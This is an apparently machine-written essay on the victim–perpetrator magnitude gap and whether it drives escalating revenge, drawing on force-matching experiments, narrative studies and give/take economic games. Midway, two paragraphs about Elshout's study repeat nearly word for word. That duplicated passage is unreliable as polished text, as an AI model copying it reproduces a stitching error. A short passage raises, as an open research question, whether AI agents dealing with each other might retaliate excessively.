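# The perpetrator–victim magnitude gap and escalating retaliation

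## What the magnitude gap is and how it could drive retaliation

The magnitude gap is the difference between how large a harm seems to its victim and how large it seems to its perpetrator. Psychologists use it to explain why two people who have hurt each other seldom agree on how much harm each has done. Some also think it explains why revenge tends to exceed the original harm.

Ana and Tom are colleagues who share an office. Ana borrows Tom's mug without asking and breaks it. In her account, she was late for a call, the mug was ordinary, and she apologised and swept up the pieces. In his, the mug was a present from his sister, Ana had already taken his things without asking twice that month, and she apologised over her shoulder on her way out. A week later, Tom takes a phone message that Ana's meeting with their manager will start half an hour early, and he doesn't pass it on. He thinks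 making her hurry into one meeting is about as bad as breaking a mug. She thinks that, over a mug, he made her look careless in front of the person who decides on her promotion.

Ana is the perpetrator of the first harm and the victim of the second. The terms identify who did a particular harm and who suffered it, not who started the conflict or who is the better person, and in a cycle of retaliation each side is both in turn. Retaliation is harm done in return for a harm received. Tom believes he is matching, which means trying to return exactly as much harm as he received. The escalation ratio is the size of the harm returned divided by the size of the harm received, so the harm grows at any step where the ratio is above 1. A spiral is a run of retaliations in which each tends to be larger than the last.

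In game theory, tit-for-tat means cooperating first and then doing whatever the other side did last. Someone who follows this rule without error has an escalation ratio of 1, so two sides can keep retaliating for one harm indefinitely, but the harm never gets bigger. A spiral requires a ratio above 1, and the magnitude gap could push it there even when both sides want only to get even.

To match a harm, a person has to make two estimates. Tom first judges, as a victim, how much Ana harmed him, and then judges, as a perpetrator, how much he is about to harm her. If victims overestimate the harm they suffer, his first estimate will be too high, and if perpetrators underestimate the harm they do, his second will be too low. Either error alone would make him return too much. Suppose that victims feel every harm as 10% larger than it is and return what they felt. A harm of 10 would lead to a reply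 of 11, which would lead to a reply of 12.1. Each side would think it had only matched the other, but the second reply would be about a fifth larger than the original harm.

That arithmetic assumes that the excess stays the same at every step, that nobody forgives or lets a harm go unanswered, and that both parties can finely adjust the harm they do. It also assumes a scale on which 10 and 11 mean something to an outsider, and Ana and Tom have no such scale. By his ratings, the escalation ratio of their exchange is about 1. By hers, it is far above 1, and a coworker at the next desk would come up with another number. A claim that retaliation escalates is therefore incomplete until we know who rated the harm.

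### Where the term comes from

The American social psychologist Roy Baumeister named the gap in *Evil* (1997), which tried to explain cruelty from the side of the people who commit it. In a passage quoted in the blog post *The Judge's Blind Spot*, he describes a discrepancy between how much an act matters to the person who does it and how much it matters to the person who suffers it, and adds, "This can be called the magnitude gap." He gives victims the motto "Never forget" and perpetrators "Let bygones be bygones". He also observes that perpetrators can recall an old act in detail and still describe it as a closed episode, leaving out the events that led up to it and its lasting consequences. Ana tells the story this way, as one mug on one morning, whereas in Tom's account the mug is the third incident in a month.

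Baumeister's wording is about how important an act is to each side, which can differ without either side being mistaken. A thief may gain only the price of a dinner by selling a ring that belonged to the owner's grandmother, and both can describe their own side correctly. Later researchers mostly narrowed the idea to ratings of severity. *The Victim & Offender Magnitude Gap* (Peters, 2023), a Groningen master's thesis that reviews 21 articles, defines the gap as the extent to which victims judge a transgression more severe than offenders do. This narrower sense matters more for retaliation, because a person who wants to return equal harm has to estimate how severe the original harm was.

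The magnitude gap was linked to revenge from the start. The description of *Evil* on Baumeister's page gives the gap between the perpetrator's and victim's viewpoints as an explanation for why cycles of revenge so often escalate. According to a blogger's summary, *a look at science of evil* (2019), he sees the gap as one reason why acts of revenge are often out of proportion to the offence, and holds that violence is often a spiral rather than a cycle.

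The psychologist Steven Pinker brought the idea to a wider readership as the "moralization gap" in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, his 2011 history of the decline of violence. He discusses it in a section headed "The Moralization Gap and the Myth of Pure Evil". The "myth of pure evil" is also Baumeister's phrase, and it refers to the belief that evildoers know they are evil and enjoy the harm they do, while their victims are innocent.

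The change of name brought some change of meaning. In his review *Pinker the Prophet*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2011) explains the moralization gap as a by-product of wanting to think well of oneself: people and states are quick to blame others and slow to see how they themselves give offence. He calls this a major cause of escalating conflict and gives the example of the Soviet leadership, which through the Cold War could not see how far its own behaviour had surrounded it with enemies. In this account the two sides disagree about who is at fault, and neither needs to have misjudged the size of the harm. Jervis finds Pinker's coverage of the research on conflict between groups and states "a bit thin", though he notes that he contributed to that research himself. He also thinks the opposite error is dangerous, because a state that too readily blames only its own actions for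 a rival's bad behaviour could repeat the lead-up to the Second World War.

### Three claims that often travel together

Writers who say that the magnitude gap drives cycles of revenge are usually making three claims. The first is that the gap exists, meaning that victims rate a harm as larger than its perpetrators do. The second is that the gap makes people return more harm than they received. The third is that this excess builds up over rounds. Each claim could be true while the next is false, so each needs its own evidence.

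The magnitude gap is easily confused with escalation. *The Complicated Psychology of Revenge* (2011), a popular article from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which Arlene Stillwell and her colleagues asked people to write about a time they took revenge and a time someone took revenge on them. People thought their own revenge had fairly restored the balance but that the revenge taken on them was excessive. The article then says that this shift in viewpoint explains why revenge often occurs in endless cycles. The gap does give the target a reason to strike again, but the stories do not establish how often targets did so or how hard. Even an endless cycle need not escalate, since a feud can continue for generations with a single death each time.

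The best evidence for treating the perception gap and excessive retaliation as separate claims comes from Elshout, Nelissen and colleagues (2019). In *Real-life revenge may not effectively deter norm violations*, they asked 139 people from a panel representative of the Dutch population to describe an act of revenge they had taken and the offence that provoked it, and to rate the severity of both from 1 to 7. On average, the avengers rated the offence 5.86 and their revenge 2.80. Three independent raters who read the same descriptions rated the offences 3.26 and the revenge 3.32, a difference well within chance. So the avengers perceived a very large gap, but by the raters' measure their revenge was not excessive.

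Two explanations could reconcile these findings. Someone who rates the harm done to him at nearly 6 and wants to match it should do something he would also rate at nearly 6, but these avengers rated what they did at less than half of that. Perhaps they held back, which brought them roughly level in other people's eyes. Or perhaps they hit back as hard as they thought they had been hit and played it down afterwards. Ratings made in hindsight cannot distinguish the two. If they held back, restraint cancels the gap, and a real bias produces no escalation.

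I would not rely too heavily on the equality, though. The raters knew each quarrel only from the avenger's account, and the targets took no part. Elshout's team asked 225 people for a story, and some of those who gave none thought the act too private to describe, so the worst revenge may be missing. The averages would also match if half the avengers overshot and half fell short by similar amounts, and the quarrels in which they overshot are the ones that might escalate.

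This equality is weak evidence, though. The raters knew each quarrel only from the avenger's account, and the targets took no part. Elshout's team asked 225 people for a story, and some who gave none thought the act too private to describe, so the worst revenge may be missing. The averages could also still match if half the avengers overshot and half fell short, and the quarrels in which they overshot are the ones that might escalate.

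The same data show that matching is harder outside a laboratory. In an experiment, a participant who has lost two euros can take two euros back. But of the 90 avengers who reported a single offence and a single act of revenge, only 25 retaliated in the same domain. The rest answered one sort of harm with another, much as Tom did. Nearly half of all the avengers waited a week or longer to take revenge. And 62% of the people who had ever felt vengeful said they had never acted on it, so their escalation ratio is zero.

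An earlier paper from the same group, *Your act is worse than mine* (Elshout, Nelissen and van Beest, 2017), studied targets of revenge as well as avengers. It examined whether the two disagree only because they choose different incidents to describe. People did choose incidents that favoured themselves, but a bias in perception remained, with avengers and targets each judging the other's act to be worse. The paper suggests only that this bias "may explain" cycles of revenge.

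Testing whether the excess builds up requires at least three harms in a row, measured on one scale, but the studies so far have only an offence and one reply. Peters, who found only three articles that compare avengers with their targets, concedes that very few studies bear on the idea that revenge pushes the two sides further apart. Henderson, in *Unmasking Malevolence*, a long review of Baumeister's book, reports that it cites research in which most homicides followed insults that escalated on both sides until one person killed the other. Those quarrels did grow over several rounds, but an investigator who starts from homicides misses the quarrels that ended before anyone was killed. Nor would the pattern identify the magnitude gap as the cause, since people also escalate to frighten an opponent or impress onlookers.

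### The rival accounts

Researchers have offered several explanations of why retaliation might do more harm than the original act, and one reason to doubt that it generally does.

- The sensory account puts the error in the body. The brain weakens sensations that one's own movement produces (sensory attenuation), so a blow given feels lighter than the same blow received; the main evidence is the force-matching task, in which a person feels a push and tries to reproduce it with equal force.
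- On the role-based account the two parties judge the same act differently because of where they stand in it, as Baumeister and his colleagues argued in 1990 from stories that people wrote as victims and as perpetrators.
- The account from misread intent rests on hostile attribution bias, a tendency to read an ambiguous harm as deliberate, which turns accidents into offences that call for an answer.
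- Between groups the driver may be competitive victimhood, a group's claim to have suffered more than the group it is in conflict with, so that neither side accepts that the score is level.
- The contrary account starts from the blood feud, a sequence of revenge killings between kin groups that hold each other collectively liable, and holds that feuding parties keep count and follow rules, which would keep the escalation ratio near 1 however each side feels.

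These accounts lead to different predictions. If the error is sensory, two strangers with no grievance should each push back harder than they were pushed, and an apology should make no difference. If people misread intent, proof that the mug slipped should make Tom's reply much milder. If the contrary account is right, a public tally of the dead should keep a feud from escalating. If groups compete over suffering, they should dispute the tally.

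The accounts also differ on whether the victim's or the perpetrator's version of events is distorted, and on how far retaliation must exceed the original harm before the exchange escalates. Both questions affect what to look for in the records. Laboratory games in which people provoke each other can show whether retaliation rises from round to round, and counts of killings can show whether it rises over the course of feuds and wars.

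Researchers have begun to put similar questions to AI systems. Language models learn from text that people wrote, much of it by people with a grievance or something to excuse, and developers then adjust the models using human ratings. Either step could pass on the bias in victims' or perpetrators' accounts. There are already signs that point of view affects models' moral judgments. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), models' verdicts shifted when the same conflict was told from a different point of view. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), a model's moral scores changed when the prompt asked it to imagine being the narrator of a dispute or the narrator's opponent. The models in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) were generally at least as inclined as people to credit victims with better moral character.

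All of this concerns judgment, so it supports at most the claim that a gap exists. Whether software agents built on such models also retaliate with more harm than they received is a separate question, which matters more as people let these agents deal with one another. No person can be both Ana and Tom on the morning of the broken mug, but a researcher can give a model the event from Ana's position, start afresh, and give it the same event from Tom's. This test, called the role swap, checks whether the judgment changes when only the position does.

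## The view that blows received feel harder than blows given

Neuroscientists have argued that the magnitude gap can begin in the sense of touch, before anyone decides who was in the wrong. Their evidence comes from experiments in which a person receives a push on a fingertip and then returns it. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill, Bays and colleagues began with the example of two children trading blows, each insisting that the other hit harder. They claimed that both children truthfully report what they feel, and that escalation is a by-product of how the brain processes touch.

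No other account of escalation is so kind to the people in it. Nobody has to lie, make excuses or hold a grudge.

### Pairs who tried to return the same push

Shergill's team tested the idea on six pairs of people. Each person rested the left index finger in a mould beneath a lever fitted with a force sensor. A motor started the exchange by pushing one person's finger with 0.25 newtons (N), about the weight of five sheets of office paper. That person then used the right index finger to press for three seconds on the sensor above the partner's left finger. The partner pressed back in the same way, and they continued for eight turns. Each person was told to apply the same force the other had just exerted, and neither knew the other's instructions.

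The force rose in every pair, by an average of 38% a turn and by 3.2 N over the eight turns. The pushes began at the weight of a few sheets of paper and ended near the weight of a full drinks can.

The participants had no quarrel and were asked only to keep the force equal, so anger is unlikely to explain the result. The experiment doesn't quite rule out a social explanation, though. A participant who felt a harder push than the one he had just given, and who didn't know his partner's instructions, might have thought the partner was cheating and pushed back equally hard. The sample was also small, at six pairs. To test whether the error came from the sense of touch, Shergill and colleagues had to remove the partner.

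### One person in both roles

They did this with the force-matching task. A motor pushed on the left index finger of each of twelve new participants, at strengths from 0.5 to 2.75 N, and the participants then had to recreate the same feeling on that finger. In the direct condition, they pressed on the left finger with the right one, through the force sensor. In the other condition, they used the right finger to move a joystick that set how hard the motor pushed.

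People came close to the original force when they used the joystick but consistently overshot when they pressed directly. Direct pressing exceeded the joystick matches by about 0.53 N plus 49% of the target force. If we treat the joystick matches as exact, someone would answer a 1 N push with about 2 N and a 2.75 N push with about 4.6 N. Shergill and colleagues summarized this by saying that a force feels about half as strong when a person generates it, which fits the light pushes better than the heavy ones.

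The joystick condition helps rule out other explanations. Bad memory for the first push, a habit of pressing hard or a misunderstanding of the task should have made the joystick matches inaccurate too. In both conditions, people judged the same sort of push on the same resting finger, but the right hand caused it differently. People have a lifetime's experience of pressing one finger on another, and the brain can predict how that will feel. They have no such experience with a joystick that controls a motor-driven lever.

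### How the brain weakens a touch it has caused

On the standard account of sensory attenuation, when someone decides to press, the brain sends a command to the muscles and a copy of it, called the efference copy, to a forward model. The forward model is a learned mapping from commands and the current state of the body to the sensations that should follow. In this case it predicts the touch about to arrive in the finger underneath. When the signals from the skin come in, the brain uses the prediction to turn them down, and the person feels what remains.

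When a motor pushes on a person, their brain has issued no command and so makes no prediction, and they feel the push at full strength. In the direct condition, a participant presses until the weakened sensation of their own push matches their memory of the motor's push, and so presses too hard.

Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025), in *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, suggest that this weakening may have evolved because touches from outside are more likely to signal a threat, and they stand out better if the brain weakens the touches it causes itself. They find it puzzling that a force someone sets with a joystick is not weakened too, since it is also self-generated and, in principle, predictable. They explain this by saying that the link between hand and force is new and has no natural mechanism. They think the weakening might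 develop with practice, but over far longer than a laboratory session.

The size of the overshoot seems to depend on how closely the setup resembles touching oneself. In *Functional Connectivity between the Cerebellum and Somatosensory Areas Implements the Attenuation* (Kilteni and Ehrsson, 2020), 28 people tried to match pushes that averaged 2.25 N. They produced an average of 2.39 N with a slider in place of the joystick, 3.92 N when pressing on a sensor directly above the other finger, and 3.26 N when that sensor was 25 cm to the side.

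A rival explanation is that any activity in the pressing finger dulls touch in general, without prediction, and that people overshoot more in the direct condition only because pressing takes more effort than moving a joystick. Neuroscientists call this dulling gating, and it does occur in a moving limb. Valè and colleagues tested the explanation with older data from 16 people. The apparatus had halved, left unchanged or doubled the force on its way from the pressing finger to the resting one, so the pressing finger's effort varied fourfold while the resting finger felt roughly the same force. If gating explained the attenuation, the attenuation should have changed with effort, but it hardly did.

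Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, accept that self-produced touch feels weaker but reject the forward-model explanation. They object that it never explains why a small mismatch between prediction and sensation should make a touch feel weak. They also note that people feel some touches less during movement even when an experimenter delivers them, so the brain has no motor command from which to predict them. They propose that the brain starts a movement by expecting it to be under way already. Evidence from the skin and muscles that the body is still would block the movement, so the brain lowers its confidence in the senses while it acts, and a less certain sensation feels weaker.

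Valè and colleagues reply that the last step is ad hoc, because other perception research gives no reason to think that uncertain sensations feel weaker, and that gating and attenuation are separate processes. Both sides cite the finding that people still feel less when they expect two fingers to touch and the fingers miss. Brown and colleagues count this against the forward model, since a missed contact is a large prediction error, while Valè and colleagues count it as evidence that the brain acts on the prediction. The dispute matters little for retaliation, since on both accounts people actually feel their own push as weaker.

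### A fixed amount or a fixed share

Researchers also disagree about whether the brain subtracts the same amount from every self-made touch or removes the same proportion, and this matters for retaliation. Let *I* be the force a person produces with the joystick or slider and *D* the force the same person produces by pressing directly. On the subtractive model, *D* = *I* + *k*, where *k* is a fixed number of newtons. On the divisive model, *D* = *k* × *I*, where *k* is a fixed multiple. An extra half newton would double a half-newton push but barely change a heavy one, whereas a fixed multiple would make every reply too large by the same proportion, however hard the exchange has become.

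Earlier studies had mostly found a fixed amount of extra force. Valè and colleagues, who include Bays and Wolpert from the 2003 team, argue that those studies should have compared direct pressing with an indirect match instead of the original push. People have to remember the original push, and their memory of each push shifts towards the average of recent ones, so they recall light pushes as heavier and heavy pushes as lighter than they were. This could make a proportional effect look fixed.

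They therefore compared the two ways of matching, in new data and in data from earlier studies. One dataset had 121 people, 93 of them new and 28 from Kilteni and Ehrsson's study. The divisive model fitted much better in every group of healthy people. It also correctly predicted that matches would vary more in the direct condition, with a long tail of very hard presses. Among the 121 people the multiple was 1.61, so someone who is accurate with the slider would press with about 3.2 N when trying to recreate a 2 N push. Self-made force therefore felt 38% weaker. The pairs of 2003 also escalated by 38% a turn, but that is a different quantity. The new estimate is smaller than the "about a half" of 2003 and comes from ten times as many people.

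Another laboratory's averages fit a pure multiple less well. In *Methodological considerations for the force-matching task*, McNaughton, Hope and colleagues (2022) tested 138 people. When participants pressed directly, they overshot a 1 N push by 0.49 N and a 2.5 N push by 0.39 N, which looks like a fixed amount. When they used the slider, they undershot the same pushes by 0.12 N and 0.49 N. The difference between the two methods therefore grew from 0.61 N to 0.88 N, as Valè and colleagues would expect, but it less than doubled while the push became two and a half times as strong. This pattern lies between the two models. Valè and colleagues also found a small fixed excess in their own data after allowing for memory.

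Another problem with using the slider for comparison is that McNaughton's participants were still getting more accurate with it at the end of each three-second measurement. The team suspected a lag between moving the slider and feeling the force. If people undershoot with the slider partly because they run out of time, comparing it with direct pressing makes attenuation look larger than it is.

### Which brains, and which machines

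To look for the mechanism in the brain, Kilteni and Ehrsson scanned their 28 participants as they felt pushes from a motor or from themselves. About half an hour later, the researchers measured how much the participants overshot in the force-matching task. Areas that process touch responded less to a self-made push than to an identical one from the motor. So did part of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement and where many researchers think the forward model is located. The more participants overshot, the more closely activity in their cerebellum and touch areas became linked during self-made touch.

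Kilteni and Ehrsson call this conclusive evidence for the cerebellum's role, which seems too strong. They concede elsewhere that linked activity does not establish cause, and that the signal could run from the touch areas to the cerebellum instead. Earlier scans also gave conflicting results. A scan of six volunteers found reduced activity on the opposite side of the cerebellum, and another study found an increase there.

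The evidence from illness is more persuasive. In the data that Valè and colleagues reanalysed, 19 patients with schizophrenia had a multiple of 1.37, against 1.71 for 19 healthy people of similar age, so the patients matched the push more accurately. Carelessness or a taste for pushing hard would not explain why people with a severe illness would do better. Many people with schizophrenia have trouble recognising their own actions as their own, as one would expect if their brains predict the results of movement less well. Teufel, Kingdon and colleagues (2010) found a similar link among 28 healthy young adults, in whom those with more delusion-like beliefs overshot less (*Deficits in sensory prediction are related to delusional ideation in healthy individuals*).

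Age, by contrast, increases the multiple. In *Ageing increases reliance on sensorimotor prediction through structural and functional differences*, Wolpe, Ingram and colleagues (2016) gave the task to 325 people across the adult lifespan. In Valè's reanalysis, the multiple is 1.45 for the young, 1.71 for the middle-aged and 1.97 for the old. The usual explanation is that signals from the skin become noisier with age, so the brain relies more on its predictions.

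The newest data confirm that overshoot increases with age but raise doubt about whether young adults overshoot. *Preserved cerebellar functions despite structural degeneration in older adults* (de Witte, Matthijs and colleagues, 2026) reports an overshoot of 0.31 N in people aged 55 to 70 and a larger one in people over 80. The 48 adults aged 20 to 35 did not overshoot. But when some participants repeated the task with the lever arranged differently, the young adults did overshoot. McNaughton and colleagues likewise warn that their estimates hold only for their own device.

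The task can show that one group attenuates more than another on the same machine, but it can't give a universal figure for how much harder people press. Individuals also differ widely. In McNaughton's study, the average direct overshoot was 0.47 N with a standard deviation of 0.76 N, so many people must have pressed too softly.

### From a fingertip to a fight

The first stretch in the argument is in the original paper, which applies a result about pressing on oneself to pressing on someone else. People who press on one of their own fingers with another feel the force in both, and the force-matching task measures the weakening in the finger underneath. *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force* (Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet, 2016) objects that people pressing on a partner can judge their press only through the fingertip that does it, so the fair comparison is with individuals who feel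 and reproduce a push with one finger. Eight people who did so pressed too hard in reply to pushes below 2 N and too softly in reply to stronger ones, and forces between pairs converged.

Takagi and colleagues also found that most pairs who sat face to face returned less force than pairs separated by a curtain. Touch should work the same way with or without a curtain, so something besides touch must influence how much force people return. They dispute that sensory attenuation can by itself explain what two people do to each other, not that it exists.

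The 2003 results are consistent with this. If people had overshot with a partner by as much as they did on their own finger, the force would have grown by more than 60% at every turn, but it grew by 38%. Shergill and colleagues did not have pairs trade pushes by joystick, which would have shown whether the force stops escalating without sensory prediction.

Scientific American's *Can't Tickle Yourself?* extends the idea to punches. The writer remembers a childhood game in which he and his older brother took turns to hit each other equally hard, and concludes that his brother really did need to punch harder to feel that he had punched the same. The article also describes a more dramatic experiment than the published paper does. In the article, the force reaches nearly 5 N within four turns, and participants insist that their partner must have had secret orders to double it. The paper reports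 eight turns, a mean rise of 3.2 N and no such accusations.

In a punch, as in a press, the brain of the person applying the force knows that the contact is coming. But a person pressing on a sensor has seconds to adjust the force by feel, while the brother had to settle the force of his punch before it landed. In McNaughton's study, people who pressed directly to match the strongest push were still about a quarter of a newton too light between 1 and 1.5 seconds after the signal to start, and pressed too hard only later. In experiments with brief taps, a self-made tap does feel weaker, so the weakening does not need a long press, but the force-matching task cannot show whether it makes people punch too hard. The brother would also have been comparing a sensation in his knuckles with one in his upper arm.

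The argument applies only by analogy to harms other than physical blows. When Tom kept the phone message to himself, Ana's embarrassment produced no sensation on his skin for his brain to predict and weaken. He may well have underestimated what he did to her, but by misjudging her situation rather than his own sense of touch. The same is true of an insult or a lawsuit.

Taken literally, the mechanism even makes the wrong prediction about war. A gunner or a pilot does harm through machinery, at a distance, which is much closer to using the joystick than to pressing with a finger, and people using the joystick came near to matching the force they had received. Even at close quarters, acting through a device may be enough to prevent escalation. In an experiment reported in *Both partners' negative emotion drives aggression during couples' conflict*, couples who chose the level of noise blasts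 for each other answered louder blasts with louder ones, but the blasts did not get louder over the course of the game.

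## The view that victims and perpetrators weigh the same act differently

For harms that involve no touch, social psychologists look to the roles of perpetrator and victim to explain the magnitude gap. In this account, the two know different facts about the act, have different reasons to care how others judge it, and stop thinking about it at different times. They may disagree about how bad it was even if both perceived everything accurately.

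Because this account fits what most people remember of their own quarrels, weak evidence for it can seem stronger than it is.

### Stories from both sides

In *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict* (1990), which set the pattern for later work, Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman collected people's true stories of being angered by somebody and of angering somebody else. They treated the first as victim narratives and the second as perpetrator narratives, coded their contents, and compared the two sets.

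Perpetrators generally presented their actions as meaningful and comprehensible, while victims tended to describe behaviour that was arbitrary, gratuitous or incomprehensible. Victims also placed the incident in a long history and wrote of harm, loss and grievance that continued after it. Perpetrators tended to write about a closed, isolated incident with no lasting implications.

The three psychologists drew on several of these findings to form a hypothesis about how quarrels break out. One person puts up with several provocations without complaining, then loses his temper over the whole series. The other person, who heard no complaint about the earlier incidents, thinks the anger is a response to the last one alone and sees it as an overreaction. Tom fits this description, since he had let Ana take his things twice before she broke the mug.

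Under this hypothesis, retaliation can escalate even if neither side misjudges the severity of any act. Suppose Ana does Tom three harms of 10, he lets two of them pass, and after the third he returns 30. The escalation ratio is 1 by his count but 3 by hers, because she knows of only one harm. If she then retaliates for the 20 she considers unprovoked, he receives a new harm of 20 after he thought they were even. The quarrel continues because they disagree about which acts his reply was for, although they agree on the size of each act.

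The 1990 stories have a weakness, though, because the victims and perpetrators were describing different quarrels. People asked to recall angering someone may choose a small matter, while those asked to recall being angered may choose one that still bothers them. Elshout's team could separate this self-favouring choice from a bias in perception, but this can't be done with the 1990 stories alone.

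### One act judged from two positions

*Actor or victim of aggression* (Mummendey, Linneweber and Löschper, 1984) held the act constant and varied only who judged it. Across four experimental designs, it compared the actor's view of an act with the victim's, the view of the person who began an exchange with that of the person who reacted, and people's judgments of their own behaviour with their judgments of the other party's. Actors consistently rated identical acts as more appropriate than recipients did, but the two groups' ratings of how aggressive the acts were did not differ significantly.

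The second result, that the two roles did not reliably differ in their ratings of aggressiveness, deserves more attention than it usually gets, because aggressiveness is closer to the size of a harm than appropriateness is. If role changes only whether people think an act was appropriate, two enemies could agree on how hard each had hit and disagree only about who had the right to. Each would keep retaliating, but neither would have a reason to escalate. A nonsignificant difference does not prove agreement, and other studies do find a gap in ratings of harm. But those studies ask people about separate events from their own lives, while Mummendey and colleagues asked about the same act.

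The comparison of initiator and reactor also applies to revenge, because retaliation is a reaction. The person who retaliates tends to think the act more appropriate than its target does, even though both know what provoked it.

Children show the pattern early. In *Being Hurt and Hurting Others*, Wainryb, Brehl and Matwin (2005) asked 112 children, in four groups with average ages of 4.8, 6.9, 10.9 and 16.2 years, for one story about a time a peer had hurt them and one about a time they had hurt a peer. The two kinds of story were equally long and detailed and described similar kinds of harmful behaviour, which makes it less likely that the children simply picked trivial cases when describing harm they had done.

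Children told fairly coherent stories focused on themselves when they were the victims. When they were the perpetrators, the same children told less coherent stories that kept shifting between their own experience and the other child's. Most victims judged the act negatively, while nearly half of the perpetrators gave a positive or mixed judgment. The stories and judgments changed with age, but at every age children saw the conflict differently as victims than as perpetrators.

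Ignorance of right and wrong can't explain those judgments. Wainryb and colleagues point to a long line of research in which children as young as three say it is wrong to hurt others, out of concern for the person hurt rather than fear of punishment. Most of that research used invented cases in which the intent was stated, such as Tommy pushing Amy off the swing on purpose. Real quarrels have no narrator to state the intent, so the children who had hurt someone could firmly believe the rule and still doubt that it condemned what they had done.

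In the children's stories, the perpetrators went back and forth between their own side and the victim's, while the victims kept to their own. This also complicates the common picture of a perpetrator who doesn't think about the victim. Wainryb and colleagues stress that they don't consider children unable or unwilling to see the other's point of view.

A more recent study added witnesses to the comparison by asking 408 adults to recall a time they had harmed someone, a time someone had harmed them, and a time they had witnessed an aggressive act. As in earlier research, they rated the acts they recalled as victims as more harmful and less justified than those they recalled as perpetrators. People most often explained their own aggression by the deliberation that led to it. Ana, for example, would say that she needed a mug, was late, and thought Tom wouldn't mind. When people explained someone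 else's aggression, they turned more to background causes such as personality, upbringing or cultural norms, and they did so most as victims. Tom would say that Ana is careless. Such explanations leave out the person's reasoning, which would make the act look sensible.

### Why the roles might produce a gap

One proposed mechanism is self-protection. People want to think of themselves as decent, so perpetrators have a motive to see the harm as small and excusable, while victims have a motive to see it as large and themselves as blameless. If this is right, the gap should grow when more depends on who is judged to be at fault. *The victim-perpetrator asymmetry is stronger in situations where blame is being assigned* (2021) states this in its title.

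That result is hard to explain if the two parties differ only in what they know, since the question of blame gives neither of them new facts. It doesn't quite rule out that explanation, because someone looking for a culprit may search his memory differently. Self-protection also doesn't require real guilt. In *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories*, Stillwell and Baumeister (1997) had people identify with one party in a story and retell it. People in both roles left out details in self-serving ways, though they had played no part in the events.

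A second explanation is that each party judges mainly from the information he has. The perpetrator knows why he acted but does not feel the pain, while the victim feels the pain but has to guess at the motive. *Do perpetrators and victims rely on different information* (2023) tested this in four studies of how people decide whether an aggressive act was justified. In three of the studies, perpetrators reported relying heavily on their own thoughts and motives. In one of those three, victims reported relying heavily on their experience of being harmed.

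On this view, the gap can arise without either person being defensive. This suggests that the two could narrow it by telling each other what they know, but one of the four studies gives a reason for doubt. As people considered the thoughts that had led to the act, perpetrators became more confident in their judgment and victims did not. A perpetrator who goes over his reasons again may therefore become surer of himself without bringing the victim closer to agreeing. In the last of the four studies, people judging their own aggression thought they were less biased than a typical person, so they would have little reason to discount their own view.

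An experiment with 92 children aged 10 and 11 suggests something similar. The children described an incident from the victim's usual perspective, while considering the perpetrator's perspective, or while considering that the perpetrator had meant no harm. The way they told the story was related to how they judged themselves and, to a lesser extent, the perpetrator, but all three groups judged the event similarly. Considering someone's motives differs from learning them, so the experiment doesn't show that an honest explanation would be useless. It does suggest that people can judge a person less harshly without changing their judgment of the act. Always assuming the worst about motives is a separate issue, which researchers call hostile attribution bias.

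The remaining explanation is that victims and perpetrators count harm over different periods. A victim may live with the consequences for months, while the perpetrator sees the episode as over once the act is done. If Tom counts every morning on which he misses his sister's present, his total keeps growing, while Ana counts one breakage. Neither has made an error that better evidence could correct. If this explanation is right, the gap should be small for harms that are over in a moment and should widen as time passes. The 1990 stories are consistent with this but can't confirm it, since victims may best remember the incidents whose effects lasted.

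Where an account of a conflict begins matters as much as where it ends. Wainryb and colleagues observe that children work out their conflicts over a series of encounters, may switch between victim and perpetrator during an encounter, and may disagree about who was which. In a long exchange of retaliations, each side can sincerely believe that the conflict began with the last thing the other side did to it.

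All three explanations may well apply to the same quarrel, but a mediator would need a different approach for each. If the parties are protecting themselves, the mediator would set aside the question of blame. If they have unequal information, they would need to talk frankly, and if they have different time frames in mind, they would need to agree on which events they are discussing. None of the evidence so far concerns what people did in return.

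### From judging to taking

Boaz Keysar, Benjamin Converse, Jiunwen Wang and Nicholas Epley (2008) extended the argument to behaviour in *Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take*. They used the dictator game, in which one player decides alone how to split a sum of money with another. They kept the outcome the same but changed whether the dictator appeared to be giving or taking. In one version the dictator holds the money and gives some away, and in the other the partner holds it and the dictator takes some.

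*The more you take the more you lose* (Medical Xpress, 2008), the University of Chicago's account, describes a version with 40 students and imaginary money. In the giving group, one player had $100 and gave the other $50. The roles then switched, and the players who had received $50 gave back $49.50 on average. In the taking group, the first player took $50 of the other's $100, so both again had $50. After the roles switched, the players who had lost $50 left their partners with only $42 on average.

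The account also says that these players took $48, which can't be right if they left $42 out of $100 and took "much more" than they had lost. They must have taken about $58. That gives an escalation ratio of 1.16 in the taking group, while players in the giving group returned almost exactly as much as they had received. The researchers ran another version in downtown Chicago, with $10 that players kept, and got the same results.

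Keysar's team think people respond to what an act means, so giving looks generous and taking looks greedy, whatever the final split. Based on further results, they conclude that the difference does not arise because losing $50 hurts more than failing to receive $50.

In Krakovsky's *How Conflicts Escalate*, Keysar says that people rate someone who gives them $50 as more generous than someone who takes $30 from them, although the taker leaves them with $20 more. The takers did not realise how greedy they looked to the people they took from. This magnitude gap appeared even though nobody was in pain, the players had no history with each other, and both could see the exact sum.

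When players kept switching roles over four rounds, taking grew from round to round but giving did not. Keysar's explanation is that the taker doesn't see how strongly the other person feels the slight, and the person slighted can't imagine that the taker doesn't see it. So the victim responds to an insult the perpetrator didn't know he had given, and the perpetrator sees the response as an unprovoked insult. Keysar told Krakovsky that someone who wants to undo a slight therefore has to do more than return what he took.

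Of all the evidence for the role-based account, this game comes closest to showing a gap that drives retaliation, but its results are harder to interpret than they look. A player who takes $58 punishes his partner and also gains $58, so he could be acting out of revenge or out of greed, with revenge as an excuse. At least in the version that Medical Xpress describes, both players' moves also changed together, so the second player had suffered a taking and was now also able to take. He may have taken more because of what had happened to him, or because a rule that allows taking makes people think about how much they can get away with.

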